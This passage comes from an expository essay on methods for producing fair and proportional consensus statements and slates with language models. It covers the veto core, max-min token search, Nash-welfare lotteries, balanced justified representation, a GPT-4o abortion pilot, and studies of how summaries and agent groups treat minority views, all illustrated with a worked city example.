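With the city's five statements there are four strikes. If the draw produces two members of P, then one of Q and one of R, they strike out B, D, A and V in that order and C remains. But about 9 per cent of the time all four strikes go to members of P, and A is left. Larger batches make such accidents rarer. The number of drafts that is certain to be enough is

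τ = (8/ε²) × ln[(32/(ε²δ)) × ln(32/(ε²δ))]

where δ is the risk of failure that the organiser accepts. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a risk of 5 per cent, the formula gives about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many strikes.

The formula does not depend on population size, so a country needs no more drafts than a town. Most of the effort goes into identifying which draft is acceptable. With the same tolerance and risk, 30 drafts are enough to contain at least one statement in the core. But Chooi and colleagues prove that any method that reliably identifies one needs a number of drafts, and a number of questions to participants, that grow with 1/ε².

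People can't realistically pick a least favourite from thousands of texts. Comparing two at a time is easier, and the algorithm can work with such comparisons, but 10,800 drafts would require about 58 million of them. At that scale a model has to predict the answers, so the guarantee applies to the predicted preferences. If the model predicts the preferences of the 15 people in R wrongly, the veto it exercises for them will remove the wrong drafts.

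### How the rules and the models compare

In tests, Chooi and colleagues needed far fewer drafts than the worst case suggests. Their voters were synthetic personas, descriptions of imaginary Americans designed to be demographically and ideologically diverse. For each run, they had GPT-5 mini write one statement for each of 100 personas and then rank all 100 statements as each persona would. They gave each voting rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then measured the winner's critical ε against the full hundred.

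They used veto by consumption to represent the veto core. In it, all participants use up their least favourite statements at the same speed until one is left. They also tested a GPT model that wrote a new statement instead of choosing one. The table gives the average critical ε as a percentage for their three most polarising topics.

| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
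| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Instant run-off | 2.03 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| Most first places | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.58 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| GPT, given 20 statements | 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| GPT, given statements and rankings | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
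| GPT, given the topic and the personas | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Counting first places did worse than drawing a statement at random, which is a good reason not to use it for this purpose. The Schulze method did much better than its critics' example suggests, with average critical ε values of about 1 per cent or less. But at the 99th percentile of the abortion runs, the critical ε of the Schulze winner was about 14 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for veto by consumption. The Borda count did as badly as Schulze in such cases, although its averages were lower. Chooi and colleagues still recommend the Borda count as a practical compromise because it is easy to compute and explain.

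These tests were easier than a real dispute might be. Every persona had instructions to look for common ground and write a "bridging" statement, so the pool contained few texts as one-sided as A. This is probably why even a random statement on healthcare scored under 1 per cent. The ranking of the voting rules is better supported than the size of the gaps between them, because the ranking was the same in data from real votes, including Polish local elections, the Eurovision Song Contest and the Habermas Machine experiments.

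The language models did well when the voters were a cross-section of the population. The researchers then repeated the test with only conservative personas. On abortion, the average critical ε of the GPT model that was given only the topic rose to 27.8 per cent, worse than the 17.5 per cent of a random statement. With progressive personas it was 1.9 per cent. The position the model presented as the middle evidently suited progressives much better. Giving the model descriptions of 20 of the conservative voters reduced the conservative figure to 10.7 per cent, while veto by consumption stayed at 0.1 per cent without them.

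Giving a model more information did not always improve its choice. On abortion with the mixed group, a model that picked from all 100 existing statements averaged 0.13 per cent, but did worse, at 5.9 per cent, when it also received the rankings of 20 voters. An organiser who has rankings would do better to count them with a fixed rule than to paste them into a prompt.

### Who writes the drafts

The protection that the veto core gives minorities depends on the source of drafts, which somebody has to choose. In the city, three sources that an organiser could defend produce three different cores for the same 100 people with the same preferences.

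| Source of drafts | A | B | C | V | D | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement equally likely | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | C and V |
| In proportion to utility, with each person's scores scaled to the same sum | 23.6% | 14.9% | 24.6% | 24.2% | 12.7% | C |
| The first choice of a random participant | 55% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 15% | A |

In the last row, the majority determines the result, even though the row looks the most democratic because everyone has an equal chance of supplying the draft. The 55 people in P can block C because they prefer A, which makes up 55 per cent of the drafts, and they need only 45 per cent. They can block V in the same way. Q and R cannot block A because they would need more than 55 per cent, and B and D together make up only 45 per cent.

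Chooi and colleagues also generate their drafts by drawing random voters, but they ask each voter for a bridging text instead of a first choice. In a group as divided as the city, that instruction could determine whether the veto core protects minorities or returns the majority's text.

They acknowledge that participants must find the source broadly acceptable. They suggest using a base model, which has had no further training to behave as an assistant, because one study found such models more politically moderate. They also suggest a model trained specifically for neutrality. The option in the middle row weights drafts by the utility they give people, so a statement is harder to block if it provides more total utility. This works well in the city, but it requires adding up scores across people, which is what makes the highest-total rule questionable.

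Treating all possible texts as equally likely does not avoid the choice. Chooi and colleagues give an example in which statements are points on a line from 0 to 1, 99 voters like only the point 0, and one voter likes only the point 1. A uniform distribution gives zero weight to the only two points that any voter likes. Someone therefore has to judge which texts are worth considering, so an organiser who relies on the veto core should at least publish the drafting instructions and a sample of the drafts.

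### Searching for the text that suits the worst-off participant

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Carter Blair and Kate Larson argue that voting on finished drafts or asking a model to be fair leaves the model in control of which statements can win. They want to reduce this influence by building fairness into the writing process. A language model prompted with a participant's opinion represents that person and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The participant's utility for a whole text is the product of its token probabilities.

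They illustrate this with two people, one for solar power and one for nuclear power, and a sentence that begins "We should". The continuation "invest in clean energy" has a probability of 0.7 for both. The next phrase, "with a diverse portfolio", has a probability of 0.8 for the first person and 0.9 for the second, so the full statement scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Ending with "prioritizing solar" instead gives 0.49 and 0.14. "Go nuclear" scores 0.2 and 0.6, and "wait and see" scores 0.1 for both. The max-min rule picks the diverse portfolio because its lower score, 0.56, is higher than the lower score of any other statement.

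No computer can check every possible sentence, so the software searches only part of the tree. One method, beam search, keeps the few best unfinished texts at each step and extends them. Another, finite lookahead, looks a few tokens ahead before choosing the next one. This can avoid empty phrases that no one objects to at first but that don't lead to a useful statement.

Blair and Larson tested both on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They measured each text's perplexity, or how surprising it was, under the model of the least satisfied participant; lower is better. Beam search averaged 2.87 and finite lookahead 4.18. Choosing the best of four ordinary drafts gave 6.35, and a version of the Habermas Machine that ran on the same small model gave 9.67. The original machine's statements scored 15.69, possibly because a different model had written them.

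The advantage of the search is less clear than it appears from these numbers, because beam search optimises the same quantity that the test measures. In a further comparison with more drafts and other judges, reported in the appendix to an earlier version, choosing the best of 50 drafts beat beam search on all three measures. Best-of-50 was ahead by 7.58 to 10.16 when the model that scored the statements was not the one that wrote them. Beam search did worse when it kept eight unfinished texts instead of four. An organiser who wants a max-min statement could therefore generate many complete drafts and pick the best, which is also easier to explain.

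A more basic problem is that a participant may disagree with a probable text. One of the three questions was whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. Two of the five participants said yes, one outright and the other in comparison with earlier ages. The sample output of beam search begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", which contradicts both of them, yet beam search had by far the best average score on that question.

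All these scores come from models, and nobody asked people to rate the statements. Blair and Larson, though, compared their utility scores with the ratings of 42 participants in an abortion survey. The correlation improved as the model was given more of each person's opinion, but they describe it as still somewhat low.

In a single run with 41 people's views on improving Bowling Green and Warren County, Kentucky, beam search again scored best. Its statement called for affordable housing, public transport, mental-health services, better roads and a welcoming community without setting priorities among them, so a council would learn little more from it than from V.

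### A lottery over statements

An organiser could also choose the statement by lottery. In the city, the obvious lottery gives each bloc's favourite statement a chance equal to the bloc's share: 55 per cent for A, 30 per cent for B and 15 per cent for D. Each bloc has a fair chance of winning, but the lottery serves all of them badly.

| Outcome | Bloc P | Bloc Q | Bloc R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over A, B and D (expected utility) | 3.45 | 1.95 | 1.2 |
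| Statement C | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Every bloc would be better off with C than with the lottery. But the lottery draws only among favourites, so it can never produce C or any other compromise that is nobody's favourite. The members of R lose most, because 85 per cent of the time they get a text they score 0 or 1.

Blair and Larson propose a lottery that avoids this. They require it to be in the *ex-ante core*, a condition that applies before the draw. Suppose a coalition S with 30 per cent of the people receives 30 per cent of the probability to spend on any statements it likes. The coalition has a valid objection if its members could do at least as well as under the proposed lottery, with at least one of them doing better:

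(|S|/n) × utility under the coalition's lottery ≥ utility under the proposed lottery

A lottery is in the ex-ante core if no coalition has such an objection. The draw among A, B and D is not in the core, because all 100 people together could assign all the probability to C.

Blair and Larson find a lottery that passes by maximising the product of everyone's expected utilities, known as Nash welfare. For the city's scores, this gives C and V a 50 per cent chance each and the other statements none. The expected utilities are 3.5 for P, 3 for Q and 3.5 for R, so every bloc does better than under the draw among favourites. In a small simulation with artificial preferences, no coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, however polarised the participants became. Coalitions could improve on both the statement with the highest total utility and a draw in which all statements were equally likely,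 and they gained more as polarisation grew.

The guarantee is harder to obtain for real texts because the method needs to list every possible text. Even with only two options for each token, there are about 10¹⁵ possible texts of 50 tokens. Blair and Larson shorten the list by choosing several tokens at a time. The lottery is then fair only relative to the texts that remain, just as the veto core's guarantee depends on the set of drafts considered. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if shortening the list removes a text that everyone would have liked.

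The council would still receive a single text, either the weekend closure or V, and nothing in it would show that the other had been equally likely. Blocs that agreed to the lottery may find the result harder to accept after they lose.

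## What makes a set of statements proportional

A lottery between C and V still leaves the council with one text. A slate lets it print several, but somebody has to decide how many each bloc gets. Election researchers faced the same problem long before language models, because voters who elect a committee also want its seats to reflect their numbers. The researchers' rules apply to slates if statements take the place of candidates.

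### Justified representation

The simplest of these rules is *justified representation* (JR), which Aziz, Brill and colleagues introduced in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2017). Each of n people approves some statements, and the slate holds k statements, so an equal share of the slate is one statement for every n/k people. JR requires that in any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement, at least one member approves something on the slate.

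Justified representation (JR) prevents a slate from ignoring a large, united group, but it does not control how much space each group gets. The misleading slate from the first section has one statement for nine people who agree and an equally long one for the tenth, who disagrees with them. It satisfies JR because all ten approve something on it. Fish and colleagues give a similar case in which a slate has three statements for three people, two of whom agree. JR allows one statement for the pair and two for the third person.

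### Adding balance

The fault, as Fish and colleagues see it, is that JR lets one statement stand for any number of people. Their own condition, *balanced justified representation* (BJR), matches every participant to exactly one statement and every statement to n/k participants, rounded up or down where necessary. Let uᵢ(α) be the utility of statement α for participant i, and ω(i) the statement matched to that participant. A slate satisfies BJR if it has a balanced matching ω for which no group S, statement α and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

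- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

A group that met these conditions would be large enough to deserve a statement, and some statement α would suit all its members to degree θ, but none of them would be matched to a statement that suits them that well. The statement α can be any text, even one nobody has written yet.

BJR excludes the lopsided slate for three people. Each statement goes to one person, so one of the pair gets a statement she does not approve. Since n/k is 1, she can object on her own. For the group of ten, BJR also requires a slate of ten statements to have nine for the majority opinion and one for the other.

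With only two statements, however, BJR still allows one for each side. Each statement is assigned to five people, so four members of the majority get the opposite opinion, but they would need a fifth to object. In the city example, a slate of A, B and D also satisfies BJR at k = 3. The matching gives 21 of the 55 people in P texts they score 0 or 1, but an objection requires 34. BJR is therefore a coarse measure of proportionality when the slate is short. Boehmer and colleagues avoid this by letting a statement's length grow with its support, so that the nine people get nine-tenths of the text.

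Without the common threshold θ, a large enough group could object whenever all its members preferred some other text, and there might be no acceptable slate. Fish and colleagues show this with six people and a slate of three. In one trio, the first person gives α a 2 and γ a 1, the second gives β a 2 and α a 1, and the third gives γ a 2 and β a 1. All their other scores are 0. The other trio has the same pattern with three texts of its own. Since the slate has only three places, at least one trio gets no more than one of its texts. If that text is α, the second and third people both prefer β, and two people are enough to object. If it is β or γ, a different pair objects. Under BJR, the second and third people have no valid objection to α, because β guarantees them both only a score of 1, which the second person already gets from α.

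### A procedure that finds such a slate

Fish and colleagues prove that a simple procedure always produces a slate that satisfies BJR, provided that the model answers its requests correctly. The procedure adds one statement at a time:

1. Ask the model for the statement that makes the n/k-th most satisfied of the remaining participants as satisfied as possible.
2. Add this statement to the slate and match it to the n/k remaining participants who like it most.
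3. Set those participants aside and repeat with the others until the slate has k statements.

To prove this, suppose a group of at least n/k people all give some text a score of θ or more. Consider the first round in which the procedure sets aside a member of the group. The whole group was still there when the round began, so the procedure could have matched that text to n/k people who all score it at θ or more. The procedure picks the text with the highest minimum score among the n/k people matched to it, so everyone matched in that round, including the group member, scores the chosen text at θ or more, and the group therefore cannot object.

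With only the five statements available, the procedure gives these slates for the city. A repeated letter stands for another version of the same position.

| Slate size k | People needed for a claim | Blocs large enough on their own | Slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | none | V |
| 2 | 50 | P | A, V |
| 3 | 34 | P | A, C, V |
| 4 | 25 | P and Q | A, A, B, V |
| 5 | 20 | P and Q | A, A, B, C, V |
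| 6 | 17 | P and Q | A, A, A, B, C, V |
| 7 | 15 | P, Q and R | A, A, A, B, B, D, V |

The short slates mix bloc statements with compromises. At k = 2, the council would read that many people want the centre closed and that everyone wants it pleasant, but not that 30 people want it open. This slate meets the condition, but it is hard to recognise as a picture of the city's opinions.

Even at k = 7 the procedure does not return the best slate. BJR requires at least three versions of A, two of B and one of D, which leaves one place free. The procedure fills it with V, because V best suits the least satisfied of the 14 people left over. A fourth version of A would also satisfy BJR. It would give the blocs 57, 29 and 14 per cent of the slate, very close to their actual shares, and would raise the average score for the matched statement from about 5.6 to 5.9. An organiser who has the ratings could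 therefore start from the procedure's slate and look for a better one that still satisfies BJR.

### How large a bloc has to be

The 15 people in R can insist on D only once k reaches 7, which lowers n/k to 14.3. At k = 6 they are two people short. D may still appear on a shorter slate, such as A, B and D, but the condition does not require it.

The choice of k therefore partly determines which minorities have a claim to a statement. Fish and colleagues treat k as given, and suggest that an organiser who can accept several sizes should produce a slate of each and keep the one that fits best. This is statistically sensible, but an organiser who already knows the blocs could choose six statements rather than seven because of what the seventh would contain. It would be safer to fix k, or at least the method for choosing it, before anyone reads the answers.

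At k = 1, the condition rules out almost nothing. Only the full group of 100 people could object, and only if every one of them scored some other text higher than anyone scored the chosen one. No score can be higher than the 6 that P gives to A, so A satisfies BJR even though 45 people score it 0. The other four statements also satisfy it. The procedure returns V because with one statement it becomes the max-min rule, but a process that returned A could also be called proportional in this sense.

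Proportionality protects minorities by giving them a share of the statements, so it gives them almost no protection when there is only one. In a single statement, they need something like the veto described in the previous section.

A group must be large enough and also agree on a text to have a claim. Thirty people who dislike the closure for unrelated reasons may have no statement that captures all their views well, in which case BJR guarantees them very little. Blocs can also combine. The 45 people in Q and R all score V at 3 or more, so at k = 3 they can jointly reject a slate of three versions of A.

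The condition also does not always give a large bloc its full share. Fish and colleagues construct a case with six people and four statements in which three people agree and the other three each hold a view of their own. The three who agree could expect two of the four statements. But BJR allows a slate with one statement for them, which suits only two of the three, and one for each of the others. The only dissatisfied person is the third member of the bloc, and one person is too few to make a claim when n/k is 1.5. This slate would fail older conditions from committee elections.

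### Errors and large populations

The guarantee depends on accurate answers from the model, which can't be ensured. Boehmer and colleagues work out how much the guarantee weakens when the answers contain errors. Their version of the procedure starts at the highest score and looks for a text that as many of the remaining people as possible rate at that level. It lowers the level only when no text has enough support to be included. If predicted ratings are off by at most β points, and the drafting step misjudges ratings by at most δ points, then a bloc may end up to 2β + δ points below what it could claim. They also prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

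In the city, prediction errors of up to one point would reduce R's claim at k = 7 from a statement it scores 6 to one it scores 4. C meets that lower standard, so the set could omit D. In the tests on the abortion survey described earlier, the average error was 0.93, and many individual errors must have been larger. Drafting can also fail. If the model's text has only half as many supporters as the best possible text would have, a bloc must be twice as large before it can count on a statement.

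These are worst cases, and the violations in simulations with 60 artificial participants were much smaller. Boehmer and colleagues also ran their procedure, which they call PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on the residents' comments from Bowling Green. GPT-4o drafted the statements and made the predictions, and each slate was tested against 100 rival statements. Between 5 and 19 per cent of the rivals showed that the slate violated the length-based version of BJR. When GPT-4o wrote the whole slate in one go after reading the same texts, the range was 13 to 65 per cent. The rivals came from PROSE's own runs, which may favour PROSE, and GPT-4o supplied all the ratings. Still, the result suggests that a slate needs to be checked for proportionality even when the model was asked for a proportional one.

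A large population creates another difficulty because a model can process only a limited number of answers at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each drafting request can cover no more than an eighth of the participants, guaranteeing BJR can take an infeasible number of requests. But their proof relies on a contrived case in which almost every small set of people has a text that appeals to them and to nobody else. Real opinions are more regular. Fish and colleagues measure this regularity by a number d, the size of the largest set of people in which, for every subset, there is a text that all its members, and nobody else in the set, rate above some level. If people's views differ along three dimensions and they prefer texts close to their own position, d is only 4.

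With a finite d, it is enough for the model to read a random sample in each round. The required size grows in proportion to

k⁴ × (d + log(k/p))

where p is the accepted risk of failure. The number of participants does not appear in the formula, so the method could in principle serve a whole country. But k enters to the fourth power. A move from five statements to seven, which would give R its claim, makes the required sample about four times as large.

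### Whole viewpoints and single points

BJR assumes that each person needs one good statement. This assumption fits a *whole-viewpoint statement*, which sets out a complete position on the question. It fits a *single-point statement* less well, because that makes one claim or proposal that people with different positions may share. If the city asked whether buses should have step-free access, most people in P and Q might well say yes, but the same people answer "poorly" when asked how well D captures their own viewpoint.

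Other conditions from committee elections add up a person's utility over the whole slate. Fish and colleagues use an example with two people and a two-place slate to explain why they rejected this for summaries of opinion.

| | α₁ | α₂ | β | β′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The statements α₁ and α₂ each match one person's view closely, while β and β′ suit both people fairly well. If each person's utilities for the two statements in a slate are added, β and β′ give each person 4, while α₁ and α₂ give each only 3. Extended justified representation therefore rules out α₁ and α₂. Under BJR, only the statement matched to each person counts, so each person gets 3 from α₁ and α₂ but 2 from β and β′, and only α₁ and α₂ satisfy the condition. Fish and colleagues argue that adding utilities would fill slates with vague, inoffensive statements, which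 reveal little about how opinions are distributed.

In the city example, if each person's scores are added, A, B and D total exactly 7 for everyone. Three versions of V total 9 each for P and R and 12 for Q. A, B and D would therefore fail the additive condition, because everyone would get a higher total from the three versions of V, even though none of them mentions cars.

The argument depends on whether utilities can be added, and for texts like V they can't. Three versions of the same platitude do not capture anyone's view three times as well as one. Adding makes more sense for single points. A resident who wants better buses, more trees and cheaper parking is better represented by a list with all three than by a list with one, even if other blocs like those points too. A council that wants a list of measures could reasonably add utilities this way. Fish and colleagues say that other choices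 would have been reasonable.

In the follow-up paper, Boehmer and colleagues show that if two statements can always be joined into a longer one whose utility is at least the sum of the two, their length-based version of BJR implies extended justified representation. In the two-person example, joining β and β′ would give both people a utility of 4, so the specific pair would fail after all. To get a slate that is specific as well as balanced, the organiser also has to ask participants how well a text captures their whole view, and treat the answer as a score for that text alone.

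### The abortion pilot

The main test of BJR with human ratings is the August 2024 abortion survey, which followed a pilot on chatbot personalisation. Fish and colleagues used one group of 100 US residents to produce a slate of five statements and a new group of 100 to judge it. They matched both groups to the US population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. For each survey they recruited 110 people, removed those whose answers looked machine-written or careless (six from the first and seven from the second), and selected the final 100 from the rest.

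GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a given group but poor at finding people who could agree on one, so the researchers split the task. The model summarised each participant's answers and rated how well 50 points taken from the summaries fitted that person. The researchers then used ordinary clustering software to group participants with similar ratings. The model wrote a statement for each group and predicted how participants would rate it, and the researchers used these predictions to choose which statement to add to the slate.

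Three of the five statements were firmly pro-choice and nearly interchangeable. One was pro-life, with exceptions. The remaining one called for legal abortion in cases of rape, incest and danger to the mother's life, and for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies, but took no position on other cases. The procedure added this statement last, when only 20 participants were left, much as V comes last in the city.

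The researchers compared the slate with one that GPT-4o wrote directly from all the answers. The second group rated all ten statements without knowing which slate each came from. For each slate, the researchers then matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Slate from the procedure | Slate written directly by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
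| People rating it "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| People rating it "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| People rating it below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared objection | 5 | 9 |

With the procedure's slate, 84 of the 100 people had a statement that captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is a very good result for five texts of three sentences each, but the lead over the direct slate is small, and some of it could be chance. The matching used the same ratings that the researchers then reported, so the figures show the best fit the slate can give these people. Both slates had this advantage, so it does not explain the difference between them.

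The last row of the table bears on BJR. A violation would require 20 people who all prefer the same rival text at a common threshold. The largest such group that Fish and colleagues found for their own slate had five members, who rated a call to make abortion illegal in all cases "exceptionally". But the only rivals were the five statements on the other slate. A larger group might have preferred some other text, so the pilot could not establish that the slate satisfied BJR.

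To see whether the slate had the right proportions, the researchers counted how many people in the first group had rated each of five example statements highest. About 60 people preferred one of two pro-choice statements, 17 wanted abortion restricted to certain circumstances, 15 wanted it to be illegal and 8 wanted it allowed only in the first trimester. Three statements for the first camp and one each for the next two is a fair division, though it leaves the last 8 people without a statement of their own. By this rough count, the camps of 17 and 15 were also smaller than the 20 people needed for a claim, so BJR did not guarantee that they would be served as well as they were.

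Abortion was probably a favourable topic for a slate, because many Americans already have a settled view on it and those views fall into familiar camps. The sample was also young, with 51 of the 100 people who judged the slate aged between 25 and 34, compared with 13.5 per cent of the population.

### What the pilot cannot say about consensus statements

Fish and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate a consensus statement, so there is no such rating to compare with the slate's 5.31. The average rating of 2.74 over all ten statements and all 100 people is not a fair substitute, because most of those statements expressed one camp's views and people in the other camps rated them low. In the city, A, B and D average 2.33 over all 100 people, while C averages 3.40. A text written for the whole group might therefore have been rated considerably higher than 2.74 in the pilot.

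The participants' answers are public, so anyone can work out which of the ten statements did best with the full group. That statement's score would be only a lower bound on what a statement written for consensus could achieve. A proper comparison would give the same people both a slate and a consensus statement, and no such test seems to have been published. It would also need more than one measure. A slate has a built-in advantage on fit, since each person can be matched to one of five texts, but the consensus statement could well do better if people were asked which output they would accept as a basis for a decision.

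### A vote before adoption

For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues would put the slate to the participants' vote mentioned in the first section. The slate would fail if any participant's own statement revealed a violation of BJR. The organiser could then rerun the process or choose a slate that satisfies BJR with respect to the statements in the vote. Even if the model's output were badly biased or somebody had tampered with it, the result would be no worse than that of a process without a model.

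Suppose the model misreads the people in R and, at k = 7, returns three versions of A, two of B, and one each of C and V. A member of R then submits D. All 15 members of R vote to give D a 6 and score nothing on the slate above 4. Because 15 exceeds the threshold of 14.3, the slate fails and the organiser has to find room for D. At k = 6 the threshold is higher, and the same 15 votes would not be enough to make the slate fail.

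This safeguard replaces predicted ratings with real ones where a prediction could hide a bloc. It works only if someone in the bloc submits a statement that the others recognise as their own and enough of them rate it. In the city, R would lose its claim if even one member were absent. A bloc could also try to block a fair slate by scoring its own statement lower than it deserves. If all 100 participants submitted a statement and rated everyone's, the full check would take 10,000 ratings, so an organiser would probably have to shortlist the challengers, which would again give someone the power to leave one out.

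## Whether minority positions can be seen in the output

The 15 people in bloc R want step-free buses before the city does anything about cars. A process can take account of that wish without mentioning it in the text, or it can print the wish and leave the rest of the output unchanged. An organiser who promises to include minorities should therefore say which kind of inclusion they mean.

### Influence, recognisability and record

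A minority has *influence* if the output would differ without its members. Its position is *recognisable* if the output contains a statement that its members would identify as their own. A *record* shows how many people hold the position and why. The table applies these three criteria to bloc R in four outputs from the earlier sections.

| Output | Did R influence it? | Is R's position recognisable? | Does it record R's size and reasons? |
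|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | Yes | No | No |
| A, B and D | Only by adding D | Yes | No |
| Five statements (A, A, B, C, V) | Yes | No | No |
| Seven statements (A, A, A, B, B, D, V) | Yes | Yes | Size roughly, reasons only if D gives them |

R affects which statement is chosen, but the text of C does not show this. Without R's 15 people, the highest-total rule would choose A with 330 points, ahead of V with 285 and C with 280. With them, it chooses C, which changes the output from a full closure to a weekend closure. C does not mention buses, and a council that read it would not know that R exists.

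A slate can also omit R's demand. If R had not taken part, the procedure of Fish and colleagues would have filled five places with three versions of A, one of B and one of V. With R taking part, C replaces one version of A, but the slate still does not mention the buses. The slate of A, B and D includes R's demand, but A and B are worded exactly as they would have been without R.

The reasons behind a position are the easiest part to lose. Even D, the request for step-free buses, omits whether these residents use wheelchairs, push prams or have trouble with their knees. The council would need to know that to choose between new buses and higher kerbs, and it might also need to know in two years, when the money for buses is available and nobody remembers the consultation.

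Members of R could reasonably value these things differently. One may prefer a weekend closure that the council carries out over a statement about buses that it files and doesn't act on. Another may accept losing this year if the demand is recorded in writing for the next budget.

### What readers infer from a single text

People who want minority positions shown in the output usually argue that readers take a single text as a sign that the group agrees, so hiding dissent misinforms them. They also argue that dissenters who cannot find their views in the text stop accepting the result.

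No published experiment seems to have tested whether readers infer agreement from a single text. Sætra argued in Communications of the ACM that the Habermas Machine may create an "illusion of consensus", but offered no data. In a simple test, researchers could show C to some readers, and A, B and D with the size of each bloc to others, then ask both groups how many of the 100 residents want the streets to stay open. It is plausible that readers infer agreement, particularly when the organiser labels the text a consensus, but the strength of the inference probably also depends on whether the text mentions disagreement.

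Expert panels have a similar problem. In a Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires anonymously, usually over several rounds, and the organisers typically declare a consensus once 70 to 80 per cent of them agree. Speed and Metwally (2025) argue in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* that such thresholds can overstate agreement and suppress useful dissent, though they do not test this claim. In the city, 70 people find that C captures their view very well, so an organiser with a 70 per cent threshold could announce a consensus on weekend closure.

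Speed and Metwally would look at the other 30 people's reasons first. In their scheme, agreement of 67 to 74 per cent counts as "operational consensus" only if the rest have minor reservations. Bloc Q wants the streets open all week, which is more than a minor reservation, so they would probably class the question as "divergent". The same ratings can produce opposite headlines, depending on whether anyone has recorded the reasons behind them.

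### What language models leave out of summaries

There is better evidence on whether summaries lose minority views. The largest study, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), collected answers from 300 people in the United States to each of ten questions, on topics such as tariffs, tipping and refugees. Five language models turned the answers into 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on criteria including how well it reflected their perspective. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries written by 18 language models from 0 to 1.

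To study minorities, researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on American tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model's summaries represented those who answered "yes" less well than the others. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, or roughly 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale that the human raters used, and was about 0.02 on AI, or roughly 0.2 of a point.

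In a second test, software picked out the opinions with the most unusual content. Across all ten questions, the summaries represented these opinions less well by an average of 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions the researchers drew at random.

The bias is consistent, but it is small and not always unfair. Any short summary will fit common opinions better than rare ones, even if it gives each its due share of space. One of the unusual opinions came from somebody who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of 1,000 answers can reasonably leave that out. R differs because 15 people make the same demand. The study mostly measures what happens to opinions held by one person, so an organiser cannot learn from it how often a model would leave out a group of that size. The scores also come from a model whose judgements correlated only moderately (about 0.48) with those of human raters.

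How people write may also affect whether their positions appear in the output. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a hypothetical city council that uses a language model to summarise comments on an urban development proposal. The summary could underrepresent informal comments, because models typically learn to summarise from news articles and government reports. An organiser could easily check for this by rewriting a few of R's answers in official prose and seeing whether the summary changes.

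The order of the inputs seems to matter less. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against, with each set presented in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a similarity score. Order had no reliable effect on measures of shared wording and factual consistency. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also found only minimal order effects in summaries of political news, typically less than 0.02 on a measure of word overlap.

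News articles are a poor stand-in for hundreds of short comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tests something closer to a consultation. Its introduction may mislead readers by listing order bias among the findings, because the analysis in its appendix, with two models and up to 1,000 comments, shows no consistent pattern. Order could still bias a summary if the comments arrive sorted by group. Ma cites earlier work in which summaries of tweets favoured whichever dialect group came first. Shuffling the comments and repeating the summary a few times would remove most of that risk with little effort.

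### When model agents stand in for people

Dissent can also disappear before anybody writes a summary if AI agents discuss a question on behalf of the participants. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used AI agents to replay 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose the cards they need to turn over to check a rule. Each agent started from the answer one real participant gave before the discussion.

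Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1 per cent ended in full agreement. The agents that replayed these groups reached full agreement in 85.2 per cent of cases in the model's chat mode and 95.6 per cent in its reasoning mode. Their agreement was not a sign that they were right. When Shao disguised the puzzle so that the model could not recall the well-known solution, 74 per cent of all groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer.

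The city's question has no correct answer, and the error there may be in the opposite direction. In a trial with 20 people who had discussed the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents held to their assigned opinions more firmly than the people did. Shao presents this as a description of five groups and draws no general conclusion.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports on 1,980 groups of five agents, which answered surveys on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. At the start, the agents' answers were about a third as far apart as those of the human participants (6.5 against 18.8 on a measure of distance). The figure rose to about 9.5 when the agents came from different model families, and to 27.7, well above the human level, when they instead had personas based on clusters of real participants. The apparent size of a minority among agents therefore depends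 heavily on their setup, so an organiser should not use it to estimate the size of a minority among people.

Flechtner seems to go too far in extending this criticism to the method of Fish and colleagues, because their model starts from real people's answers and so does not have to invent a spread of opinion.

### Whether dissenters withdraw their acceptance

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the third premise. The researchers asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Of these participants, 86 explored a display that placed other participants on a line from opposition to support. They could click on a person to read and hear parts of an interview about that person's life and experience of the issue. All 181 then saw a decision that went against their own vote.

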